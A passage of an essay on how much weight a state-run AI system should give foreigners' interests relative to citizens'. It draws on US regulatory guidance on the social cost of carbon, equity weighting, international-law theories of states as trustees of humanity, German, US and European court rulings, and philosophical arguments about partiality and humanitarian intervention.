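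Opponents can also invoke the presumption that acts of Congress apply only within the United States unless they say otherwise. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because a refrigerator standard binds people who make or sell refrigerators in the United States, no matter who benefits. But the argument might persuade a judge who already thinks Congress legislates for Americans.

A deeper limit is that the carbon cases are about harm that Americans cause. The foreign part of the $51 is damage abroad from American emissions. Counting it resembles the no-harm order as much as it resembles equal weighting, and it fits the ordinary idea that people should pay for the damage they do. A system set to w = 1 would also count benefits that Americans could provide to foreigners they have never harmed, such as the tuberculosis vaccine that the defense agency's AI proposed. *Zero Zone* offers much less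 support for counting those benefits.

### What applies now

On 31 January 2025, in the White House's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), President Trump ordered OMB to revoke the 2023 circular and reinstate the 2003 one. The Transportation Department had already returned to the 2003 version on 29 January, according to the Sabin Center's *DOT Halts Use of Social Cost of Carbon, Reverts to 2003 Circular A-4*. Trump's energy order of 20 January had disbanded the group responsible for the carbon estimates and required agencies to report global effects separately from domestic ones, partly to "prioritize the interests of the American people". CEQ, the White House environmental council, quoted those words when it withdrew its own climate guidance.

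Jeffrey Clark, the acting head of OMB's regulatory office, then issued *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* on 5 May (Clark, 2025). Under it, agencies should consider greenhouse gas emissions only where a statute plainly requires it, and then only to the minimum extent. They should count only domestic effects unless the law requires more. Clark expected the occasions for putting a dollar value on emissions to be "few to none". Any dollar estimates agencies still make should follow the 2003 circular as far as the law permits. Chemnick (2025) reported in *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon* that the guidance revoked the $190 figure.

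Clark told agencies to ask the Justice Department about "nonacquiescence" if an appeals court held that a statute requires them to put a number on emissions. Nonacquiescence is the government's practice of declining to follow an appeals court's reading of the law in other cases. Clark's memo also includes a disclaimer that it gives no one an enforceable right, as almost all executive guidance of this kind does. So a citizen couldn't sue an official for ignoring the memo, though the official could lose her job.

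He said he dropped the figure because of uncertainty about everything from economic growth to the discount rate. An economist who worked on the Biden estimate partly agrees. In the Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Social Cost of Carbon Is Gone*, he argues that reasonable changes in assumptions can produce almost any number, but he also objects that "unquantifiable does not mean small." If a harm is left out of a total because it is too uncertain to price, an AI that ranks options by that total would treat the harm as if it didn't exist.

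Officials can leave out even Americans' interests in this way. *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* (Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi, 2026) describes a January 2026 rule on pollution from gas turbines. The Environmental Protection Agency reported companies' costs and savings but put no dollar value on the health benefits, though it had valued such benefits for 30 years. The three economists think Congress should let one of its own agencies, such as GAO, publish independent estimates. Such an agency could also report effects abroad, whatever the President thought of them.

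Neither version of Circular A-4 would directly govern the secretary's order to set w = 1, because the circular covers regulations and her order is an internal instruction to engineers, probably in a national security programme. Its companion, Circular A-94, is more relevant because it covers federal programmes, including long-lived projects of the kind that would build an AI. In *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, OMB director Russell Vought (2025) revoked the 2023 text and restored the one from 1992. Under OMB's *Circular No. A-94 Revised* (1992), analysts should focus on benefits and costs to American citizens and report effects outside the country separately.

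If the secretary needed a benefit-cost analysis to justify her programme, she would therefore have to show that it was worth the money to Americans. She could report the effects on other countries separately. But the circular covers how her staff evaluate the project, not what goal they give the finished system. A President who liked the idea could also replace the guidance as quickly as Trump did.

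### Why equal dollars are not equal people

Even if a future President restored the global estimate, it wouldn't weigh everyone equally, because it adds up dollars, and rich people have more of them.

Economists usually value a harm by asking what the victim would pay to avoid it. Someone who earns $80,000 a year might pay $1,000 to keep her house from flooding, but someone who earns $2,000 can't, even if the flood would ruin him. The Center on Global Energy Policy's essay explains that the Biden estimate is the sum of what each person would pay, and cites the philosopher Paul Kelleher's conclusion that this method systematically undervalues people with fewer resources.

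The effect is largest for deaths. American agencies value small reductions in many people's risk of dying at about $13 million per death prevented. If that value falls in proportion to income, a death in a population that earns one-fortieth as much counts as $325,000. The EPA scaled deaths by national income in roughly this way to get its $190 figure. An analyst could truthfully report that she had counted foreign dollars at w = 1, even though she had counted a very poor foreigner's life as one-fortieth of an American's.

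The standard correction multiplies each person's gains and losses by an equity weight:

(reference income ÷ person's income)^η

The exponent η describes how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. At η = 0 a dollar is worth the same to everyone, and the correction disappears. At η = 1 it is worth twice as much to someone with half the income. With a reference income of $80,000, a person who earns $2,000 gets a weight of

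(80,000 ÷ 2,000)^1 = 40

so a $50 loss to him counts as $2,000. For comparison, a $1,000 loss to the person on $80,000 counts as $1,000. This seems right if what matters is how much the loss hurts, since he loses 2.5% of his income and she loses 1.25% of hers. The correction also brings the $325,000 death back to $13 million.

The answer depends heavily on η. The factor for the same two people is about 175 at η = 1.4, the value OMB suggested in 2023 for analysts who chose to use such weights, and 1,600 at η = 2. Anyone who tells an AI to weigh people's interests equally has to pick a value for η, and this choice could easily matter more than the choice between w = 0.5 and w = 1.

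*Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective*, published by the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, argues that many federal agencies could already use income weights and that the weights would correct a bias against poorer people. The Biden administration left them out of its carbon figure. According to the Center on Global Energy Policy's essay, the administration said that including them would make the estimate inconsistent with the rest of the analysis, which counted every dollar equally. Fraas and colleagues don't discuss income weights, but they consider it a bad precedent that the administration changed OMB's guidelines to support its social justice initiatives.

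### British and German figures

The British Treasury uses equity weights more readily, but its Green Book, the manual for appraising government policies, considers costs and benefits to UK society. The 2022 edition suggests an η of 1.3, which gives someone on half the median income a weight of about 2.5. Applied across borders, the same exponent would give the person on $2,000 a weight of 121 relative to the person on $80,000, but the Treasury doesn't apply it that way in ordinary appraisals. Under the 2003 edition, a proposal like option D, with a net benefit overall but a net cost to the United Kingdom, generally should not go ahead.

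Britain avoids deciding how much foreigners count when it values carbon. In 2009 it stopped valuing emissions by the damage they do and began using the cost of meeting its own climate targets. The values published in 2021 start at £241 for a ton emitted in 2020. This is higher than the American $190, but calculating it doesn't involve weighing harm to foreigners. Parliament decides how far to cut emissions when it chooses the target, and officials use the carbon value only to find the cheapest way to meet it.

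The German Environment Agency, a federal body that advises the government, has come closest to weighing people equally. It counts climate damage worldwide and applies equity weights. Its 2020 guidance used average income in Western Europe as the reference, so the agency valued a loss in a poor country at roughly the amount that would hurt a typical Western European equally. It recommended a value of €195 per ton emitted in 2020, or €680 if the welfare of future generations counts as much as that of people alive today. It has since raised both figures.

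The choice of reference income mostly doesn't favour Europeans, although it appears to. A lower reference would shrink every weight by the same proportion, including the weight on what Germans pay to cut emissions, so the ranking of options would stay the same. The ranking goes wrong only if someone adjusts the damage and not the costs. Strictly, the agency's readers should also give extra weight to costs that fall on poor Germans.

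German ministers swear to serve the German people, yet German officials have published a carbon cost that counts harm to a Bangladeshi about as heavily as harm to a German. They could do this partly because the figure is advisory. Germany's Climate Protection Act requires federal bodies to include a carbon price when they plan investments and purchases, but the legal minimum comes from the national charge on fuel emissions, which was €55 a ton in 2025.

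## Does existing law already oblige a state to count foreigners?

The German Environment Agency counted harm to Bangladeshis because its experts chose to, and a later government could drop the practice. Some international lawyers argue that states don't have this choice, because a government is a trustee for people outside its borders as well as for its own citizens. On this view, an official who set w = 0 would breach a duty under existing law. If these lawyers are right, the secretary could try to defend w = 1 as a generous way of doing what the law already requires.

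### Two hundred families in one building

In *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity*, the international lawyer Benvenisti (2013) concluded that a government has to answer to foreigners as well as its own citizens, because its everyday decisions shape the lives of people in distant countries who have no vote on them. He compared sovereignty in the past to owning a large estate, separated from its neighbours by rivers or deserts, and sovereignty today to owning a small apartment in a crowded high-rise that two hundred families share and none can leave.

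Benvenisti's summary in *AJIL Symposium*, an online debate about the article, gives three grounds for this. Self-determination is supposed to let a people control its own life, but neighbours who decide only for themselves can take that control away. All individuals have equal moral worth, so a government that treats foreigners differently owes them a justification. And the earth belongs to everyone, so a state that keeps others off part of it must explain why.

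The duties Benvenisti derives from these premises fall well short of equal weighting. A state must take foreigners' interests into account when it makes and carries out policy, and it must give the people it affects a voice in the decision. It must also accommodate their interests when it loses nothing by doing so, and in a catastrophe it may have to accept some loss. Legislatures, executives and courts all have these duties, even if other states don't reciprocate. Benvenisti accepts that governments may have good reasons to put their citizens first, and he keeps the duties minimal because he is wary of imposing global burdens on states when there is no system for sharing them.

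The rule about costless help works as a tie-breaker. If the defense agency's two missile-defense designs protect Americans equally well at the same price, it must choose the one that also protects foreign cities. Any w above zero, even one in a million, gives that result. Once the second design costs Americans more, the duty normally stops applying. The theory doesn't require option B, in which citizens forgo 10 million units so that foreigners can gain 50 million, unless the foreigners face a catastrophe.

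A state can recognize foreigners' equal worth and still give their interests less weight, because equal worth entitles them to reasons for the difference. A government could tell them, for example, that its citizens pay for it and that other peoples have governments of their own. Foreigners may sometimes find these reasons unconvincing, especially if their own government has collapsed.

Benvenisti also described the duties as "a limiting set of obligations rather than an enabling one", a feature Alvarez (2013) also noted in *AJIL Symposium*. A duty to listen to foreigners therefore gives the secretary no new power to spend money on them. Benvenisti explains in a note that his 2013 article examines sovereignty from the standpoint of international law, not constitutional law. Even if he is entirely right, she still needs a statute to authorize the spending.

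### Fiduciaries of humanity

Criddle and Fox-Decent extended their test of legitimate government across borders in their 2016 book *Fiduciaries of Humanity* and restated the argument in *The Internal Morality of International Law* (2018). They think international law gives states their powers on the condition that they use them on behalf of every person subject to those powers. If a state holds a terrorism suspect abroad and denies him humane treatment, nobody could say that it acts on his behalf, so it loses its claim to authority over him.

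Fox-Decent and Criddle's best example is the refugee. International law divides the earth's surface among states. If every state could turn away a woman fleeing persecution, she would be trespassing wherever she stood, and nobody could claim the division was made on behalf of humanity, since it left her out. They conclude that states are fiduciaries for humanity as well as for their own people, and that they must share the work of protecting refugees.

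The condition covers people who are *subject to* a state's power. An earlier article, *The Fiduciary Constitution of Human Rights* (Fox-Decent and Criddle 2009), likewise bases human rights on a relationship between a state and the citizens and noncitizens under its power. A man in Malawi whom an American vaccine could save isn't obviously under American power, though he might be if an American superintelligence ran the world's medicine supply. Even then, the state would owe him "due regard" for his legitimate interests and like treatment of like cases, and a government could argue that a citizen and a foreigner are not like cases.

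Part of Fox-Decent and Criddle's theory counts against some versions of the mandate. They hold that no state may dictate terms to another, because states are legal equals, and they object to arbitrary power even when its holder doesn't abuse it. Suppose the United States switched on an autonomous sovereign system at w = 1 and let it settle the world's disputes. The system would give foreigners' interests full weight, but the United States would still have imposed it on everyone. On this theory, a state needs other countries' agreement even if it chooses a fair value of w.

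In *R2H and the Prospects For Peace* (2018), the philosopher David Luban defends a related idea, "responsibility to humanity". He argues that states should consider outsiders' interests, especially the interest everyone shares in subduing dire threats to world peace. A race to build superintelligence could well be such a threat, but a state could respond to it with a treaty or a pause without giving foreigners equal weight in anything else.

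### Trusteeship's bad record

Empires used the language of trusteeship too. Emer de Vattel, an eighteenth-century Swiss jurist, wrote that the earth belongs to mankind in general, and used the idea to argue that Europeans could lawfully settle land whose inhabitants made no constant use of it. The powers that met in Berlin in 1885 to divide up Africa professed concern for Africans' moral and material well-being. According to the *Introduction* (2015) to an issue of *Theoretical Inquiries in Law* on the subject, the historian Andrew Fitzmaurice traced how "protection" came to mean conquering people to save them from their own supposed barbarity.

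Benvenisti (2015), in *The Paradoxes of Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity*, replied that people impose duties on trustees because they have no good reason to trust them. He would keep the word "trustee" because its history serves as a warning, which would be lost with a softer word like "stewardship". He also thought that foreigners mainly need a voice, and that redistributing money to them without asking still treats them as objects.

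This reply defends his own theory better than it defends a humanity-wide mandate. An AI at w = 1 might estimate a Bangladeshi farmer's interests accurately and count them in full without her ever hearing that it exists. She could have more control over her life if the system ran at w = 0.1 and its operators had to hear and answer her objections.

### Objections from democracy

*Eyal Benvenisti's World Is Already Here (Even in the United States)* (Opinio Juris, 2013) describes how Washington might adopt the theory. Agencies could write international impact statements, like the environmental ones they already write, and congressional committees could invite foreign witnesses. The article says both are unlikely, partly because members of Congress believe they represent only the American people. But it also points out that foreigners already get a hearing through corporate lobbyists, their own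 governments and campaign groups. These channels help a foreign carmaker much more than the girl in the Azerbaijani village.

Voters can remove an official who neglects them, but foreigners can't. If she owes duties to both, voters may find it hard to tell whether a bad result came from incompetence or from her concern for outsiders. Equal weighting creates a lot of this trouble, but the duty to listen creates little, because she can hear a foreigner out and still decide in her voters' favor.

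Kumm (2016) gives states the first say over what counts as a domestic policy problem and how to respond, unless there are good reasons for international law to intervene. Von Bogdandy and Schmalz (2013), in *AJIL Symposium*, admired the theory as a middle course between utopian hopes and resigned pragmatism, but proposed that the meaning of a state's sovereignty should depend partly on its own constitution. Germany and the United States could then have different obligations to foreigners, and their courts have already reached very different results.

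McCrudden, in *AJIL Symposium*, tested Benvenisti's argument on Britain's refusal to let prisoners vote after the European Court of Human Rights had ruled against it. British defiance could encourage governments with much worse records to ignore the court as well. He sympathized with the idea of duties abroad, but objected that Benvenisti never explains why people have equal worth, which leaves unclear what follows from that equality. He found no historical evidence that humanity ever gave states territory on conditions. He also doubted that the duties are minimal, since they cover any decision that may harm anyone outside the state.

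McCrudden suggested simpler grounds, including enlightened self-interest and promises. The secretary has already tried arguing from self-interest, which supports equal weighting only while it benefits the state. Promises are more useful to her because states have made many of them in treaties.

### What the world court meant by "trustees of humanity"

On 23 July 2025 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, unanimously answered a question from the General Assembly on what states must do about climate change. The opinion isn't legally binding, but Gamboa, Munda and colleagues (2025) say it has great weight as a moral and persuasive authority.

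In paragraph 156 of the text published by the United Nations, the Court described intergenerational equity, or fairness between generations, as the idea that "present generations are trustees of humanity" who must preserve dignified living conditions and pass them on. The trustees are generations, not states, and the people they look after are mostly not yet born. The paragraph doesn't compare citizens with foreigners. In the next one, the Court limited the principle to guiding the interpretation of existing rules, without displacing them or going beyond them, so nobody could sue a government for breaching the principle alone.

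The duties the Court did find come from treaties and from custom, which is practice that states follow because they regard it as law. Under custom, a state must use all means at its disposal to prevent significant harm to the environment, including the climate system. The Court based this duty on a general no-harm principle, which it traced to the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949. In that case it held Albania responsible after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. The duty is one of conduct, so a state that takes every reasonable precaution and still fails to prevent harm has not broken it. The standard of care for the climate is strict, and it includes assessing risks and, where appropriate, notifying and consulting other states. States must also co-operate to protect the environment.

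Both duties are part of customary international law, so they bind the United States even though it left the Paris Agreement in January 2026. States owe these duties to the international community as a whole and may have to make reparation for a breach, as UCLouvain's *ICJ, Advisory Opinion of 23 July 2025* explains.

The opinion concerns the environment, but the no-harm principle behind it is broader. A government whose AI sabotaged a neighbour's power grid would find it very hard to defend its conduct. Still, the principle does not prohibit all harm to foreigners. If an AI helps American farmers sell more wheat, foreign farmers lose income, and customary international law does not forbid that. Option C, in which citizens gain 10 million units and foreigners lose 5 million, could therefore be lawful or unlawful depending on the kind of loss.

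In *Trustees of Humanity*, Benvenisti (2026) called the Court's wording a striking convergence with his theory. He argued that the opinion rejects a purely domestic view of a sovereign's responsibilities and requires states to take others into account when they act. He also thought his framework could settle when states' duties over greenhouse gases arise, a question he said the Court had left open. The duties to consult and to prevent harm support his view better than the Court's wording does. But a state can comply with both duties even if w is very close to zero.

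Countries differ in how their courts treat customary international law. Article 25 of Germany's Basic Law ranks the general rules of international law above statutes. In *The Paquete Habana* (1900), the U.S. Supreme Court said that American courts turn to custom where there is no treaty and no controlling executive act, legislative act or judicial decision. A President could argue that an order on how much weight an AI gives foreigners is a controlling executive act.

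### A right to share in scientific progress

The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (1966) comes closer to requiring benefits for foreigners. Under Article 2, each party must take steps towards fulfilling the covenant's rights "individually and through international assistance and co-operation", to the maximum of its available resources. Article 15 recognizes everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and the value of international contacts and co-operation in science. Unlike the companion covenant on civil and political rights, the economic covenant has no clause limiting its coverage to people within a state's territory and subject to its jurisdiction.

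A lawyer could make a respectable argument from this. If a rich state's superintelligence discovers a cheap cure for tuberculosis, everyone has a right to benefit from it, and the state has promised to help fulfil that right through international co-operation. The UN committee that monitors the covenant has held since 1990 that states are obliged to co-operate in this way, particularly those in a position to assist. But the committee's comments aren't legally binding. When governments negotiated a complaints procedure in the 2000s, delegates from Britain, France and Canada, among others, said that international assistance was an important moral obligation but not a legal entitlement.

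Even the committee's reading requires much less than equal weighting. The covenant gives no formula for dividing resources between rights at home and abroad, and it is mostly about securing things like health, food and education for people who lack them. A Swiss banker can't use Article 2 to demand a larger share of America's computing power, though a Malawian patient has a strong claim to the cure.

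The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights is the treaty that best supports sharing an AI's benefits with foreigners, but it doesn't bind the United States, whose companies lead the field. President Carter signed it in 1977, but the Senate never approved it. Germany ratified it in 1973, Britain in 1976 and China in 2001, and France, Japan, India, South Korea and Canada are also parties. The United Arab Emirates, which is investing heavily in AI data centres, has not joined. China and the United States made almost the opposite choices on the civil and political covenant, which the United States ratified in 1992 and China has only signed.

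### Foreigners before the German Constitutional Court

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has done more to protect the rights of foreigners abroad than the other courts compared here. Reporters Without Borders and several journalists, most of them foreigners living outside Germany, challenged the law that let Germany's foreign intelligence service intercept foreigners' communications abroad. In May 2020 the Court rejected the government's argument that the Basic Law's rights didn't protect such people. It held that Article 1(3) binds German public authority to those rights without limiting this to German territory. At least the privacy of telecommunications and freedom of the press therefore protected the journalists against German surveillance. The Court gave parliament until the end of 2021 to replace the law.

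The judges accepted that foreign surveillance can serve legitimate ends, but demanded stricter limits and independent oversight. They did not require identical protection everywhere.

The climate case of March 2021 included complainants from Bangladesh and Nepal, who argued that Germany's emission cuts were too small to protect them. The Court let them bring the complaint because it couldn't rule out a duty to protect them. It then left open whether that duty exists, since Germany would not have breached it in any case. It added that any such duty would have to differ from the one owed to people in Germany, because a German government can't build flood defences in another sovereign country. The complainants living in Germany partly won, because the Court found that the law pushed too much of the burden of cutting emissions past 2030 and so threatened their future freedom. The complainants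 from Bangladesh and Nepal couldn't rely on that argument, because the future German restrictions would not apply to them.

Two Yemeni men who lost relatives in an American drone strike in 2012 brought the third case. American forces relay data for such strikes through their base at Ramstein in western Germany, and the men wanted Germany to do more to ensure that the use of the base complied with international law. In July 2025 the Court held that Germany has a general mandate to protect fundamental human rights and the core rules of the law of war, even in cases abroad. This mandate becomes a specific duty to a foreigner only if the case has a sufficient connection to German state authority and there is a serious danger of *systematic* violations of international law. The men lost because the Court didn't find such a danger.

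Foreigners' claims were strongest when German officials intruded on them, and weaker when the harm came from an ally or from worldwide emissions. None of the three groups asked Germany for a share of its wealth. The 2020 ruling would apply if a German ministry's AI read foreign journalists' email. But none of the three rulings would give Bangladeshis much legal basis to sue if the AI sent their country no vaccine.

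### The American rule

The U.S. Supreme Court decided *USAID v. Alliance for Open Society International* a month after the German surveillance ruling. Congress had funded groups fighting HIV abroad on the condition that they adopt a policy opposing prostitution. In 2013 the Court held that this condition violated American groups' freedom of speech. The groups then asked for the same protection for their legally separate foreign affiliates.

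The Court refused by five votes to three. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that neither foreign citizens outside US territory nor foreign organizations operating abroad have rights under the Constitution. He acknowledged a possible exception for places under complete American control, such as Guantánamo Bay, where the Court had in 2008 let detainees challenge their detention. Justice Breyer, in dissent, thought the case was about the American groups' own speech. He also denied that the Court had ever adopted such an absolute rule.

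An official who set w = 0 would therefore not violate the constitutional rights of most people abroad. But the decision doesn't forbid her to set w = 1 either, because it concerns what foreigners can demand from the government, and Congress can still give them more.

British law lies in between. The European Convention on Human Rights protects everyone within a state's "jurisdiction", which can include people abroad. The European Court of Human Rights held in 2011 that the Convention covered Iraqis killed during British security operations in Basra, and in 2023 that it covered two men living abroad whose communications British agencies might have intercepted. But in 2024, when six young Portuguese people sued 32 other countries along with their own over climate harm, the court held that merely affecting people abroad does not bring them within a state's jurisdiction.

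### Which instruction does each duty support?

The duties can be matched to the three possible orders: do foreigners no harm, take them into account, or weigh them equally.

| Duty | Whom it binds | Nearest instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Hear foreigners, consider their interests, help where it costs nothing (Benvenisti) | Every state, if the theory is right | Take into account |
| Use power on behalf of those subject to it (Fox-Decent and Criddle) | Every state, if the theory is right | No harm, with due regard for their interests |
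| Prevent significant environmental harm | Every state | No harm, within the limits of reasonable care |
| Co-operate to protect the environment | Every state | Take into account |
| Assist other countries and share the benefits of science | Parties to the economic covenant, so not the US | Take into account |
| Respect privacy and press freedom when spying abroad | Germany, and the UK in part | No harm |
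| Act against an ally's systematic violations | Germany, if the link is close enough | No harm |
| Respect foreigners' constitutional rights abroad | Not the US, except perhaps in places it completely controls | None |

No duty in the table requires w = 1. Most set a minimum standard of conduct, and an official who meets it may still prefer her own citizens. CORDIS's *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity*, the final summary of Benvenisti's research project, claims that the law already imposes duties towards others on states, even if it doesn't acknowledge the trustee view of sovereignty. The table supports this claim, but these are duties to consider and protect foreigners, and an official could fulfil all of them at w = 0.1.

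Setting w = 1 wouldn't guarantee that she fulfilled them, either. Suppose a German system at w = 1 calculates that reading a thousand foreign journalists' messages would prevent a bombing, and that the bombing would do more harm than reading the messages. It would recommend reading them however few safeguards the journalists had. Under the 2020 ruling, the intelligence service would still first need a law that set proper limits and provided for independent oversight.

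## Would equal weighting wrong the citizens who paid for the system?

The law sometimes lets an official choose how much weight to give foreigners, for example when a statute tells her to consider them but doesn't say how much they count. Her fellow citizens could still object that equal weighting is unfair to them, since they paid for the system. Philosophers have debated a closely related complaint, that a government wrongs its own people when it spends their money and risks their soldiers' lives to stop a massacre abroad.

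Most of their answers depend on what people gain, which the A/B example has so far left out. Suppose each citizen's 1 unit under option A is a modest tax refund. In one version of option B, the foreigners who gain live where malaria is common, and each one's half unit is a bed net that slightly lowers the risk of dying. In the other, they live in rich countries, and the half unit is a shorter journey to work. The gains are the same size by assumption, so a system set to w = 1 picks B in both versions.

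### Must foreign policy serve only the nation?

The philosopher Allen Buchanan's *In the national interest* (2005) exam ​ines what he calls the Obligatory Exclusivity Thesis, the view that the national interest alone should always determine a state's foreign policy. Many state leaders and diplomats openly hold this view, and the influential international relations theorist Hans Morgenthau wrote that the national interest should be "the one guiding star" of foreign policy. Buchanan reads the thesis generously, allowing other considerations to decide when a choice makes no difference to the nation. That amounts to w = 0 with a tie-breaker. It requires A in both versions, unless B somehow does the official's own country more good than the refund.

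A weaker claim is that a government is always permitted, but not required, to follow the national interest alone. Buchanan called this the Permissible Exclusivity Thesis and concentrated on it because if a government isn't always permitted to put the nation first, it can't always have a duty to do so. An online *Review of “In the national interest” by Allen Buchanan* describes his main objection, that nobody can consistently hold this thesis and take human rights seriously. If every person has rights, there are things a state may not do to foreigners however much it would gain. But the thesis lets a state put its own interest above every other value whenever it likes, so a powerful country could attack a weak and peaceful one for profit.

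The reviewer complained that Buchanan gives little reason to believe in human rights. This is a fair criticism of the philosophy, but few officials could use it, because nearly every government claims to accept human rights. Buchanan's argument rules out a policy of ignoring foreigners even when their basic rights are at stake, but it gives the commuters no claim.

One defence of exclusivity is what Buchanan called fiduciary realism. It holds that a leader's overriding moral duty is to advance the nation's interest, even against her own conscience. This moral claim is separate from the legal doctrine of fiduciary duty. Fiduciary realism also relies on a view of world politics that comes from Thomas Hobbes, in which no world government keeps the peace, states are roughly equal in power, and each puts its own survival first. On this view, it is rational to dominate others before they dominate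 you, and moral rules don't apply.

Buchanan answered that states often cooperate where their security isn't at stake, and that companies, campaign groups and voters can change what a state wants. He also objected that, under fiduciary realism, a little more comfort for a rich and secure nation would always take priority over a great improvement in the lives of the world's poorest people.

A race to build superintelligence looks more like Hobbes's world than ordinary diplomacy does, so fiduciary realism is most plausible during the race. An official could reasonably refuse to share anything that a rival might use against her country. But the argument for ignoring foreigners assumes that states are roughly equal in power, which is no longer true once one state has a system far stronger than anyone else's.

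Morgenthau's own defence was more practical. He feared that states guided by morality would force their moral views on others, and he thought leaders would do less damage if they acted as though the national interest were supreme. Buchanan replied that most moral systems aim at peaceful coexistence, and that human rights backed by institutions also restrain crusading states. Morgenthau's worry still applies to a mandate to serve all of humanity, because one country's engineers would decide what counts as a gain for everybody else.

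### The argument from humanitarian intervention

Buchanan had earlier attacked the idea that a state is simply an association for its members' mutual advantage. His test case was humanitarian intervention, the use of force in another country to protect people there from mass atrocities. Arvan (2009), in *In Defense of Discretionary Association Theories of Political Legitimacy*, lays out the argument in steps, which run roughly as follows:

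1. If the state is only an association for its members' mutual advantage, it must aim only at its own citizens' interests.
2. Morality sometimes requires a state to carry out a humanitarian intervention.
3. If so, the state must sometimes aim to advance noncitizens' interests.
4. So the state must sometimes aim to advance noncitizens' interests (from 2 and 3).
5. So the state is not only an association for its members' mutual advantage (from 1 and 4).

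Genocide is the usual example for the second premise. *The Liberal Case for Humanitarian Intervention* (Tesón 2001) discusses Srebrenica, a UN enclave in Bosnia, where Bosnian Serb forces captured between 7,000 and 8,000 men and boys in July 1995 and killed almost all of them. The UN commander had vetoed air strikes until the last minute. If the association view were right, every state could ignore such killings without any government failing in its duty. Buchanan called this the "Swiss model".

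The association view comes in two forms. In the simple form, a government must do what is best for its citizens, while in the democratic form it must do what they decide. Under the democratic form, citizens may vote for a humanity-wide mandate, but they would do nothing wrong by voting against one.

Arvan rejects the first premise because the two best-known theorists Buchanan had in mind never accepted it. Locke held that everyone has a natural duty to protect the rights of all mankind. He also thought charity gives a person with no other means a right to "so much of another's plenty as will keep him from extreme want". People who form a state still have these duties. Rawls required a state both to be just to its own members and to promote basic human rights everywhere. Both theorists let a state pursue its citizens' particular interests as well as these universal ones.

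This disagreement is smaller than it seems. An association whose terms include duties to outsiders is no longer *only* an association for mutual advantage, which is what Buchanan had concluded. Neither side thinks a state may always ignore foreigners.

Arvan also distinguishes a state's internal legitimacy, its ability to justify its power to its own members, from its external legitimacy, its ability to justify that power to humanity. Humanity can demand that a state promote and protect basic human rights. Citizens can demand more, including votes, opportunities and a fair distribution of wealth. Arvan thinks it is a country's own business whether it meets Rawls's standard for distributing wealth. A system set to w = 1 would give a citizen's further claims on her own government no more weight than a stranger's. On Arvan's view, a government using such a system could satisfy humanity's demands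 and still fail its own members, at least if they had not agreed to the arrangement.

### What taxpayers and soldiers may refuse

Dobos (2013), in *Is Unilateral Intervention Always Unethical?*, argues that whether an intervention wrongs the taxpayers who fund it depends on whether they have a moral duty to pay. If they do, the government does not wrong them by making them pay. If they do not, it forces on them a sacrifice they have every right to refuse, which plausibly breaches their trust.

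The answer can depend on how much each citizen must pay. Dobos imagines a state that plans to stop atrocities in a neighbouring country, which may require a long and expensive occupation. Its taxpayers may have no duty to bear that cost alone, but if the UN arranges for other states to share it, each taxpayer's part may shrink to something she does have a duty to pay. In the A/B example, choosing B costs each citizen the whole refund of 1 unit. If ten states of the same size split the cost of the bed nets, each citizen would give up only a tenth of a unit. Citizens could well have a duty to pay for the bed nets, especially at the lower price, but they almost certainly have no duty to pay for comfortable strangers' quicker commutes.

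Tesón likewise limits the duty to help people in grave danger to what rescuers can do without unreasonable loss to themselves, but equal weighting has no such limit. Under Option D, foreigners gain slightly more than citizens lose, and 10 million citizens lose 0.4 units each. That may be bearable once, but after a hundred such decisions each citizen would have lost 40 units, and the system would still recommend the next one. An official could cap the total loss, but the system would stop weighing everyone equally once citizens reached the cap.

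Soldiers have a stronger complaint than taxpayers. Tesón thought Buchanan's argument could justify using taxes to support foreign elections or human rights courts, but left open whether a government may send troops. Some libertarians deny that a government may force anyone to fight, even for their own country. Others accept conscription for national defence, because everyone benefits from being defended and would prefer that someone else do the fighting, but reject conscription to defend foreigners.

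Tesón replied that rescuing foreigners can raise the same problem, because people who favour a rescue may hope others will take the risk. But he conceded that fewer people want such rescues than want national defence, and that some who refuse are sincere objectors rather than shirkers. He therefore argued that governments must send volunteers before conscripts, because volunteers have left it to the government to decide which wars are worth fighting. He later rejected conscription for humanitarian wars altogether.

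Running an AI doesn't by itself put soldiers in danger, so in this respect it is more like foreign aid. But following its advice could endanger them. If a system at w = 1 calculated that an invasion would save 5,000 foreigners at the cost of 1,000 conscripts' lives, it would recommend the invasion. Tesón's rule would forbid officials to follow that advice while volunteers were available.

These arguments about intervention also start from extreme cases. In *On Altruistic War and National Responsibility*, Dobos says that on the dominant view, only massacre and ethnic cleansing justify armed intervention. Buchanan's chapter *The Internal Legitimacy of Humanitarian Intervention* accepts that a state's primary duty is to its own citizens, and concludes that governments need special procedures for authorizing wars on behalf of others. So even Buchanan, a leading critic of the view that states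 should serve only their national interest, doesn't give foreigners the same weight as citizens.

### The case for putting compatriots first

Defenders of partiality needn't think that foreigners are worth less. David Miller (2005), in *Reasonable partiality towards compatriots*, argues that special duties come from attachments that are valuable in themselves and don't rest on injustice, and that national attachments meet both conditions. Friendship is an easier example, since someone who gave her friends no more time than strangers would hardly be a friend, and she wrongs no stranger by giving her friends more. Miller also thinks that a purely cosmopolitan morality lacks the motivation that national solidarity supplies. Even if an AI system can help foreigners without solidarity, taxpayers may need it before they agree to fund the system.

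David Miller (2008) adds in *National responsibility and global justice* that nations can be responsible for the results of their collective decisions. Suppose two countries start equally rich, and one invests in science for thirty years while the other spends the money on stadiums. Equal weighting would give both populations the same claim on the first country's AI. Many people in the first country would think this unfair, and Miller's theory helps explain why. But he limits national responsibility where people lack political control or face severe outside constraints, so a villager under a dictatorship can't be blamed for how her rulers spent the money.

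Miller does think that justice requires protecting everyone's basic human rights. But when other governments fail to protect their people, he thinks outsiders have a comparatively weak duty to step in, and that this duty generally comes second to social justice at home. The bed nets would therefore have to be weighed against whatever Americans or Germans owe their own poor.

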